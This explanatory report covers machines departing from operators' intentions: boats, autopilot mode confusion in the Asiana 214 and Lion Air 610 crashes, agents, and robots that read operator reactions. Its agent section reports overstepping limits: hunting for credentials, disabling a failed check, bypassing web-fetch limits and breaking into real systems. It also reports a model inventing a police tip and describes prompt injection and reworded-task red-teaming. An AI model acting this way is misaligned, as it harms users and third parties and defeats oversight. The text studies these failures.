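Fast obstacles cause a different problem. Water skiers can appear within 15 metres of a boat, and one approaching at 10 metres per second would cover that distance in 1.5 seconds. An expert needs about 15 seconds to change course abruptly from 30 knots, because they have to reduce power, turn the rudder and then gradually restore power. No adjustment to the push would give a boat at that speed enough time, so it would have to detect skiers from further away or travel more slowly.

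### Boats that follow the wrong plan

A boat can also go to the wrong place by following a route that was entered incorrectly. According to one architect, beginners often add waypoints by accident and realise only when the trip takes longer than expected. Some then edit the route while the boat is moving, even after being told to stop it and leave automatic mode first. The rudder and engines take time to respond, so a sudden change at high speed can send the boat off course again. His team doesn't let beginners set waypoints on their first attempt.

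These are followed slips, as when the arm fetches the coffee because its user's hand jerked, and they can be very small. An engineer gave the example of a map on which 2 centimetres represent 20 metres of water. A waypoint misplaced by 2 millimetres on that map is 2 metres off in the water, which is the whole safety margin he expects beginners to keep from the shore.

Even a carefully placed waypoint can be wrong if the map is out of date. The same engineer said that riverbanks can shift 15 to 20 metres between the flood and dry seasons, while most electronic maps show only one season. Operators therefore sometimes steer the boat around the area by hand to mark a safe zone before switching to automatic control.

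Boats can also lose their satellite signal, for example under metal bridges. Only 3 of the 25 boats in the survey had inertial navigation, which estimates position from the boat's own movements when the signal drops out. If the software's position estimate is wrong, its log can show the boat on its planned line when it is somewhere else, so comparing the log with the command won't reveal the departure.

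### Modes and automation surprises

An aircraft's autopilot has modes, and the same control can have different effects in different modes. The human factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods wrote about the resulting errors in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* (1995). With Charles Billings, they later described a broader problem, automation surprises. As Degani and Heymann summarise it, operators have difficulty understanding an automatic system's current status and the consequences of interacting with it.

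*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) defines a surprise as something the system does that the operator's mental model, or understanding of how the system behaves, did not predict. Mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about the system's current mode, is a common source of surprises.

Rushby analyses an example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that would level the aircraft off. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off and automatically disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster.

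Turning the wheel earlier in the climb would have changed only the rate of climb, but now it cancelled the levelling off. The aircraft kept climbing with no upper limit. As it passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain's diagnosis was wrong, since altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable to such an input was a display window changing from "ALT" to blank, which nobody could have read and understood in a tenth of a second. The autopilot did not depart from its instructions, because it executed the captain's last command correctly. But the command did not match his intention. He wanted to climb faster to 5,000 feet, and in that mode his command meant climbing faster indefinitely.

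### Asiana 214: an override that also switched off speed control

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying it selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. The autopilot started a climb instead, because the aircraft was below the altitude the crew had selected. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle.

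Moving the levers also switched the autothrottle, which can adjust the engines to keep a chosen speed, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots monitoring the approach noticed. At 500 feet, the aircraft had just slowed to the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still idling and it kept slowing. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. By then its speed was about 110 knots, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*.

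HOLD mode is meant to make it easier for pilots to override the autothrottle. Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that in older aircraft, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the engines temporarily. With HOLD, the autothrottle gives way when the pilot moves the levers. At San Francisco, the pilot's override stopped an unwanted climb, but it also removed the speed control he still needed.

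The crew could have restored speed control by switching off both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time. But the two were never off together, and the aircraft's manuals did not mention the technique.

According to GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology, Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014), the airline argued during the investigation that the autothrottle should have maintained the proper speed even in HOLD. The NTSB's finding of probable cause centred on the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and aborted too late. It listed the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training as contributing factors. These accounts are compatible, because although the pilots should have watched their speed, a design that stops controlling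 speed as a side effect of another action depends heavily on their doing so. A designer can reduce that dependence by making the machine clearly show everything that an override switches off.

### Lion Air 610: an override that did not last

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, reported in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that MCAS, an automatic system that could push the nose down, took its data from a single sensor, which was faulty.

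Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor's reading was wrong by 21 degrees, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should have done nothing. After the pilots countered this, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, in line with guidance from the US aviation regulator, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots' responses were wrong given MCAS's repeated activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They also criticised Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS.

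A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. They didn't know about MCAS either, but a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and his help seems to have been crucial, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Bellamy (2019) reports that the crew used the stabiliser trim cutout, a procedure that stops automatic systems from moving the horizontal stabiliser. MCAS used this tail surface to push the nose down. The override was effective, but pilots had to work out that they needed it while several other warnings were active. Two flights are too few to show how much of the difference was due to the third pilot.

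MCAS activated four times before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in 2019. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that it became harder and eventually impossible for the crew to oppose MCAS with either the control columns or the electric trim. An override that works at first can stop working if the operator doesn't find the cause in time.

Other aircraft have long had systems that push the nose down to prevent a stall. Most use two sensors and don't push if the sensors disagree, according to the aviation site Code7700. After the accidents, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors too. The revised system also activates only once in response to wrong data, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*. Comparing the sensors makes a wrong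 push less likely, and limiting the push helps pilots keep control even if they don't know what is causing it.

### Finding mode confusion before deployment

Designers can look for surprises by having test pilots fly a simulator, but this covers only a small fraction of the possible situations. Rushby proposes describing both the machine and the operator's mental model as state machines, which list states and the events that lead from one to another. In a technique called model checking, a program then runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they no longer match.

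In a simplified version of the altitude example, the autopilot has three states: armed, levelling off and climbing without a limit. The captain's mental model has only two states, one in which the aircraft will stop at the set altitude and one in which it won't.

| Event | Autopilot's state | Captain's expectation | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain arms altitude capture | Armed | Will stop | Yes |
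| Aircraft nears the set altitude | Levelling off | Will stop | Yes |
| Captain changes the climb rate | No limit | Will stop | No |

If the captain changes the climb rate before the aircraft nears the set altitude, the autopilot stays armed and nothing goes wrong. The surprise depends on the order of events, so a test pilot could easily miss it. Using a slightly more detailed model, Rushby's program took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that causes the surprise.

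He then tried a fix that Leveson and Palmer had proposed after analysing the same case by hand, keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reached the set altitude. This removed the original surprise but created another. If the captain pressed the button to hold the current altitude, the autopilot would disarm altitude capture while the captain still expected it to be armed.

Rushby undid the part of the repair that caused this, and the program found a further problem. If the captain pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, he would expect to cancel the levelling off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the program then found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states. Each check took a fraction of a second, so designers can repeat it after every change.

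Rushby also modelled a captain who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed, which produced many disagreements. When he added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the captain look at it before every action, no action led to a surprise.

Degani and Heymann use a related procedure that takes a description of the machine, the user's tasks, the interface and everything the user has been told about the machine, and determines whether that information is enough to do the tasks correctly. It does not start from a guess about the operator's beliefs. The procedure is directly relevant to accidents like Asiana 214, where the documentation described the automation inadequately.

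Researchers have also applied model checking to systems for drivers. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) identified 23 transitions for which a specification allowed more than one behavior, and 52 where the interface could leave the driver unsure of the system's state. The 23 came from three ambiguities in the specification, so counting transitions can make a design look worse than it is.

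### What model checking misses

A check that finds no errors shows only that the two models agree. Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and his model of the captain was a simplification too. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that the method proves properties of an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. Scaling down usually means leaving out quantities such as exact altitude and time. Rushby's model includes the order of events but not the tenth of a second that made the display useless. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby therefore combined model checking with simulations that include time in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013).

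The method also does not assess whether operators can recall the right mental model or have enough attention. For Asiana 214, a check could have shown that pulling the levers to idle can switch off speed control while the pilot still expects it to be on, if an analyst had included this expectation. It could not have predicted that three pilots would fail to notice the change.

For Lion Air 610, the check would have found the accident sequence only if the analyst had included a false sensor reading among the possible events. A mental model based on what Boeing had told pilots would not have contained MCAS, so its prediction would have differed from the aircraft's behavior the first time MCAS pushed the nose down. The check could not have tested whether pilots respond within three seconds, which requires putting real pilots in a simulator.

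## Why do software agents take steps their users did not ask for?

An unmanned boat stops at a branch because its designers wrote a rule about obstacles, and an autopilot has a fixed set of modes. An AI agent has far fewer such rules because its language model chooses each step during the task. The agent's software gives the model the user's request and the current state of the computer, such as a screenshot or the output of the last command. The model proposes an action, anything from a click to a newly written program. The software executes the action, adds the result to the model's input and repeats the cycle until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

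The user words the request, and the model makes most of the choices after that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the AI company's internal log of agent incidents, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and programmers often keep some on their own computer and others on a server shared with colleagues.

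| What the agent did | What it settled without the user |
|---|---|
| Listed the branches on the server | Which copies to clean up |
| Selected some of them with a search pattern | What counts as old |
| Issued a command to delete them | Whether cleaning up means permanent deletion |

The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. If so, the deletion was a mismatch, but it's debatable whether it was also a departure, since "clean up" can mean "delete".

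Some of these choices change a result without the user seeing them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of instructions for a scoring program that omit how to treat unanswered questions. Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B answers only 60 and gets 55 right. A wins by 60 to 55 if unanswered questions count as wrong, but B wins by 92 percent to 60 percent if they are excluded. The agent has to pick a rule to finish the program, and either version runs without an error.

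### Harm from ordinary requests

An unstated assumption can also be dangerous. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked to set up a remote-login account with limited privileges. It changed the login settings for the whole machine rather than for that account, which made the machine easier to attack. They argue that users can't prevent this by writing better instructions, because a complete instruction would have to list every constraint, and people use natural language to avoid doing that.

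To search systematically for cases in which agents do harm that users did not ask for, researchers started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. Language models proposed harms that could plausibly occur during each task, along with small changes of wording that would make those harms more likely. This produced 361 starting points. An agent then attempted each reworded task. If it did no harm, a model revised the wording for another attempt, up to ten times. Other models checked that each version still resembled a plausible request, had a safe interpretation and did not ask for the harm.

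Up to 72.5 percent of the starting points that involved the operating system eventually led Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to do harm, as did up to 60.8 percent of those that involved several applications. The figures for OpenAI's Operator were 81.6 and 67.8 percent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 did harm in 85 to 87 percent of a sample of 120. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers counted only tasks that the agent had completed five times without harm as originally worded. They did not apply this filter to Opus, so its higher figure doesn't prove that it was less safe.

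These rates do not show how often agents fail in everyday use, because the method keeps searching until it finds wording that makes the agent fail. Between 69 and 86 percent of the successful attempts needed at least one revision. The automatic judge also overcounted harmful cases, since three researchers confirmed only 79.5 percent of the harmful verdicts they reviewed. If the same share held for all of Haiku's operating-system tasks, its rate on them would fall from 72.5 percent to about 58 percent.

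The failures occur in more than one model, however. Jones and colleagues gave 117 of the confirmed wordings to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35 and 54 percent of the wordings caused harm at least once. Agents often deleted too much when given vague requests to clean something up. The researchers think these failures happen because agents don't reliably preserve data, limit the scope of their changes and use as little access as possible when the user hasn't mentioned these things.

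### When asking helps

An agent could ask the user instead of assuming. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. They had a language model shorten 500 detailed descriptions of software problems, removing important information. A second model played the user and answered the agent's questions using the full description.

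When the prompt required agents to ask, they solved up to 74 percent more problems than when they worked from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own.

Agents were much worse at deciding whether to ask. In another experiment, each agent received either the full or the short description and could choose whether to ask questions. It was told that it could ask if anything was unclear (neutral prompt), that it should first check that it had all the necessary information (moderate prompt), or that asking was critical to success (strong prompt).

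| Model | Prompt | Failed to ask when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 100% | 0% |

The burden on the user depends on how many requests are incomplete. If 10 requests in 100 lack important details, Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate prompt would ask for clarification on about 9 of them, but it would also interrupt the user needlessly on about 22 of the other 90. Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt would ask for clarification on about 8 and interrupt needlessly on about 3. A user interrupted 22 times for no reason might well turn the questions off.

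One interruption can also contain several questions. When asking was compulsory, Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder six, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet 4 exploring the code first and asking only for what it couldn't find there. Asking didn't save Sonnet 4 any steps either, as its average rose from 65 to 75. These figures probably understate the burden on a real user, because the simulated user was always available and had the full description.

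*Asking What Matters* (2026) follows this up by measuring how much each type of missing information affects success and using the results to train agents to ask more useful questions. This could reduce needless interruptions, but an agent can also go wrong when the request is clear and it has already encountered the relevant limit.

### Going past a restriction

Anthropic's log includes an agent that hit a login error during a task and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another agent tried to release some software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with the check turned off. Both were still working on what the user wanted. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager and says it is hard to catch because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving.

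Software agents have also taken unrequested steps on other people's websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups the cases into four categories. Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on their own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

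Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though a language model cannot have seen anyone.

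Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (WRKO, 2026) adds that Anthropic is improving its monitoring and plans to report on model behavior more often.

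In a test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Because the task itself was to break into something, this rate is a poor guide to how often an agent would exceed its scope on an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

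### Misjudging the situation

Agents also make simple mistakes. Jones and colleagues give the example of an agent that correctly infers that the user wants to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save" because it misjudges where the button is. They exclude such errors from their study because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. They also exclude merely irrelevant actions, which Ning and colleagues include in a classification of misaligned actions.

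More capable models may still misjudge what an action will affect. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

An agent can also misjudge its situation because people have misinformed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Similarly, on Lion Air Flight 610, MCAS acted on a false sensor reading.

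But the false information doesn't fully explain the models' actions. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic calls the actions misaligned, although the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise and in some cases tried to end it. It evidently doesn't use the term only for models that pursue goals of their own.

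These incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as severe. It has also built a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model unexpectedly gains internet access during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

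The model receives the user's request, web pages, files and messages all as text. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in content that the agent is likely to read, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of a file with an instruction to send the user's private settings to an outside address. An agent that obeys departs from the user's instructions by following the attacker's. This example is an illustration, not an entry from the incident log, so it does not show how often such departures happen.

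Delegation can make the problem worse. Some agents pass parts of a task to other agents, which get their instructions from the first agent, not the user. If one of these other agents reads a page containing a planted instruction, it can return a corrupted result to the first agent, which never read that page.

### Why no list of departures is complete

Rushby's program could check every sequence of events for his model autopilot because the final version of the model had only seven reachable states. A robot arm can make infinitely many movements, but engineers can describe them with six dimensions and a gripper, then limit the arm's speed, force and reach.

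A boat's software can limit how far the boat strays to 20 metres either side of a line, but a designer can't set a similar limit for an agent that types commands, because commands have no comparable dimensions. With the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible strings of 20 characters. Most of them do nothing, but two that differ by one character can have completely different effects, such as deleting one file or a whole folder. The agent can also write new programs and use websites its designers have never heard of.

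Anthropic says that even its list of permission settings too broad to be safe will inevitably be incomplete. Many of its rules for blocking actions instead describe effects, such as irreversible data loss, so a classifier must judge whether a particular command would have that effect.

Designers can also restrict what the agent can reach. A model tested without live web access can't submit a form to a police website, even if nobody thought to forbid it. But it can't do legitimate work on the web either, and each connection a user restores for a task also makes actions possible again that nobody has listed.

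## Can a machine tell from its operator's reactions that it has done the wrong thing?

No designer can list everything a machine might do wrong, but an operator often recognises a mistake when she sees one. Software that could detect her reaction would not need such a list. Researchers have looked for usable reactions in operators' commands, pushes, gaze, facial expressions and brain activity.

### The angle between the command and the movement

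The simplest signal needs only the machine's own log. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, compute the angle between the operator's command and the executed action, which they tested against how much control 24 people felt they had:

θ = arctan2(|executed × command|, executed · command)

For two movements (a, b) and (c, d) in a plane, the size of the cross product is |ad − bc| and the dot product is ac + bd. The function arctan2 converts these into the angle between the movements, which ranges from 0 degrees when they have the same direction to 180 degrees when they have opposite directions.

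In the earlier blending example, the woman pushes right, (1, 0), and the software steers straight ahead, (0, 1). An equal blend gives (0.5, 0.5). The cross product and dot product of her input with this blend are both 0.5, and the blend is 45 degrees from her input. A machine share of 0.8 gives (0.2, 0.8), for which the cross product is 0.8, the dot product is 0.2 and the angle is 76 degrees.

Software can calculate this many times a second, but the angle doesn't depend on whether she gets what she wants:

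| Case | Angle | Does she get her tea? |
|---|---|---|
| She pushes left, the arm goes left | 0° | Yes |
| Her hand jerks right, the arm goes right | 0° | No |
| Her hand jerks right, the arm goes left | 180° | Yes |
| She pushes left, the arm goes right | 180° | No |

A machine that correctly repairs an operator's slip scores as badly as one that departs harmfully from her instructions, and a machine that follows the slip gets a perfect score. The angle also ignores speed, and it is undefined when the operator lets go of the stick, because (0, 0) has no direction. Most programming languages return 0 for arctan2(0, 0), so an arm that kept moving after she let go would appear to be following her instructions perfectly. The robot that Collier and colleagues used avoids this problem by moving only while the joystick is in use.

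The operator's next action is more informative. She has little reason to resist if the arm has corrected her slip, but if it is taking her to the coffee by mistake, she may push harder the other way, stop the arm or shove it aside.

### Pushing the robot

A robot can detect a shove without touch sensors. Its software measures the torque, or turning force, at each joint and subtracts the torque the robot's own movement should require. If the remainder stays above a threshold for several readings in a row, something is pushing on the arm.

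In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) trained a neural network to work out what such a push means. It chooses between five meanings: move the path this way, keep a greater distance, slow down, stop, or go to the other target. The training and test data came from 500 recorded episodes, with pushes lasting 0.53 to 1.98 seconds. On paths held back for testing, the network's average F1 score was 0.904. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of pushes of each type that the network finds with the share of its answers that are right.

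The network relied heavily on context. With only the force of the push and the robot's planned speed, it scored 0.583. Adding the distance to the edge of the work area and the directions of the possible targets produced most of the improvement. Even with all the information, it often confused "move the path" with "keep a greater distance", since people express both by pushing sideways. It also missed about 11 percent of the pushes that meant "stop", so an operator would still need a separate emergency stop.

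A push is good evidence that the operator wants something different, but weaker evidence that the robot made a mistake. She may have changed her mind about which part to remove next, in which case the robot was right until then. The network also has no category for accidents, so it would assign one of the five meanings to an accidental bump if the bump were hard enough. Song and colleagues do not report how many people pushed the arm, and they list the lack of adjustment to individual operators as a limitation.

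### Where the operator looks

People can move their eyes faster than their hands, so gaze might reveal a problem before the operator corrects it. In *Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson and Admoni (2018) recorded the gaze of 24 people who used a joystick to make a robot arm spear food on a plate. Normally, people looked only at the tip of the tool or at the food. When the robot's elbow got in the way, they looked at the elbow, and when the arm blocked their view, they moved their heads to see past it. Each of these patterns occurred at least five times.

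Aronson and Admoni proposed that software should learn what normal gaze looks like and treat any deviation as a sign of trouble. Designers would not have to anticipate each failure, and where the operator looked would hint at the cause. They did not build the detector. It would also react to events unrelated to the robot, such as a friend interrupting from the hallway, although pausing the robot might be sensible then too.

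Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025) tested detectors in *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks*. Twenty-six people wearing eye-tracking glasses each solved four puzzles with a robot that placed some of the pieces. Once per puzzle, the robot either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece or put a piece in the wrong place. The researchers trained classifiers on data from 25 people and tested them on data from the remaining person, repeating this for each person.

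Using gaze data from the first five seconds after a failure began, the classifiers were about 90 percent accurate for freezes and 80 percent for misplaced pieces. The result for misplaced pieces matters more, since software can detect a 15-second pause without tracking anyone's eyes. These tests gave the classifiers the start time of each failure, which a working robot wouldn't have. When the classifiers instead repeatedly checked the most recent 3, 5 or 10 seconds of gaze, the best accuracy fell to about 60 percent.

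Gaze can also be a deliberate command. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that decodes brain activity while users imagine movements, and lets them cancel a wrong reading by looking away. Decoding was 70 percent accurate on recorded data and 86 percent accurate in live use. Some of this improvement came from combining readings over time, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of cancelling alone.

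### Brain responses to an error

When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called the error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. It consists of a short negative peak, a short positive peak and a longer negative tail, and it is usually detectable within half a second. It occurs even if someone else made the error, and people don't have to learn to produce it.

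*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to correct a robot this way. Each participant sat in front of a robot called Baxter. A light showed the participant which of two objects was correct, and Baxter then moved its arm sideways towards one of them. Software analysed the next 0.8 seconds of the participant's brain activity, and if it detected an error response, Baxter switched to the other object.

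In an analysis of the recordings, the software was right 64 percent of the time when people controlled Baxter, compared with 56 percent by chance. When they only watched, the figures were 65 and 59 percent. The software was less accurate when it ran live, because it had less data to learn from.

Even with 64 percent detection accuracy, Baxter would have reached the right object more often by ignoring the electrodes, because its first choice was right 70 percent of the time in the sessions with control. Accuracy was low partly because the researchers set the detection threshold to favor catching errors over avoiding false alarms, reasoning that a missed error could break a process or injure someone.

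When the software misread a person's brain activity and Baxter abandoned the right object, the person's brain produced a second error response, about twice as large as the first. The software could detect this second response with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 58 percent by chance. Baxter did not use it during the experiment, and the result comes from only four people.

Results since then have varied widely. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of people working with robots. Average accuracies in these studies ranged from 54 to 87.2 percent, and most of the studies simulated the robot's unexpected behavior. The highest figure is encouraging, but as the Baxter results show, accuracy means little without knowing how often the robot was wrong.

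Timing is another obstacle. According to *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals*, a study of a simulated mobile robot, the delay before the response varies from 250 to 500 milliseconds with task complexity. The software therefore needs to know when the error became visible. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues fixed a mechanical switch under Baxter's arm to record the instant it moved. There is no such instant when a boat gradually drifts off its planned line.

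The response also indicates only that the operator perceived an error. It may not occur if the operator doesn't notice that the arm has picked up the wrong cup, and it may occur if the operator misunderstands a correct action. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) takes this into account. Participants watched a software agent move through a maze, and the researchers labelled each recording by whether the participant reported perceiving an error.

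Unreliable readings might be more useful for training a robot than for correcting it immediately, because errors in individual readings can partly average out. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a classifier trained on recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make errors. The classifier's output then served as simulated human feedback for training a robot's control software. A live operator's signals could be harder to use than these recordings.

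### False alarms and missed errors

Every detector needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The puzzle study shows how many false alarms an apparently good detector can produce. Its 26 participants saw 312 normal actions and 52 misplaced pieces. When the classifiers knew when each action began, they caught about 90 percent of the misplaced pieces and were about 80 percent accurate overall. If those rates apply to this mix of actions, the results would be roughly:

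| What the robot did | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced a piece (52) | 47 | 5 |
| Acted normally (312) | 68 | 244 |

More than half of the alarms would be false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, at 86 percent, but would miss every error. In the continuous test, which is closer to real use, the type of classifier that caught the most failures was less than 50 percent accurate, and the most accurate type, at about 60 percent, caught the fewest.

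The harm from a false alarm depends on how the machine responds. Baxter switched objects, so a false alarm turned a right choice into a wrong one, whereas a robot that pauses to ask a question loses only a few seconds.

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot whose software looks for changes in facial expression and for remarks that might be reactions to an error. If it detects a possible reaction while the robot is moving or within three seconds afterwards, the robot pauses and asks a question such as whether everything is going according to plan. If the person indicates that nothing is wrong, the software temporarily becomes less sensitive to facial expressions.

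Fourteen people used this robot, and another 14 used one that waited for them to report errors. In an assembly task, the first robot detected errors after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 for the second (p = 0.002). But facial expressions and casual remarks accounted for only 38.5 percent of the first robot's detections in that task and 53.8 percent in a packing task. People reported the rest themselves, sooner than people using the second robot did, perhaps because the first robot's questions encouraged them to speak up.

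Participants generally liked the questions, even those triggered by false alarms. One had not planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling a robot it was wrong. So an operator who says nothing isn't always satisfied. However, each person did only two short tasks, and people might find the questions more annoying after a week.

### Operators who adapt to the machine

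*Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) shows that operators change their behavior in response to what the machine does, although many of these methods assume they don't. In one experiment, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a ball into bubbles on a screen. They played once with full control, once with an equal blend of their commands and the software's, and once with the software doing all the steering and using their key presses only to predict which bubble they wanted.

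People popped more bubbles the more control the software had, but they also changed how they steered. With the equal blend, many aimed in a general direction or at groups of bubbles and left the precise movements to the software. When the software did all the steering, 10 of the 24 said they pressed keys more or less at random, and 8 said they gave very little input. The software still used those key presses to infer what they wanted.

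In another experiment, 30 passersby used a joystick to position a robot arm above one of two cups of candy, while software meant to assist them pulled the arm towards three other points, none of them above a cup. When the person's command and the software's were blended equally, people succeeded in 35 percent of their first four attempts (120 in total). Everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts, though about half had an easier setting for the last four. Some found positions where their command and the software's pull balanced out. At least one person first moved the joystick around to see how the arm responded, which software could easily mistake for evidence of a goal.

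This kind of adaptation can make a command misleading. Suppose the woman wants the arm to go straight ahead, but the software keeps pulling it left, (−1, 0), with half the control. She learns to push diagonally to the right, (1, 1). The arm then executes (0, 0.5), which is the direction she wants, yet the disagreement angle is 45 degrees. The steady disagreement is a clue that the software has the wrong goal. But software that treats her command as the direction she wants will infer that her goal is on the right.

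Both tasks were simple, and Aronson and Short caution that people may not adapt as well to more complex ones. Gaze could provide a second source of evidence about the operator's goal. Aronson and Admoni found in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* that joystick input predicts goals less well when users have to switch between control modes, and that software then also needs other signals.

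### Late reactions and lost interest

Reactions are also harder to interpret outside the laboratory. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup. The 49 people who used it reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, but took 18.8 seconds on average to do so. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average considerably. Even so, a robot that waited for a reaction could already have poured the coffee onto the table.

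Many of the reactions were also common when nothing had gone wrong:

| Reaction | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
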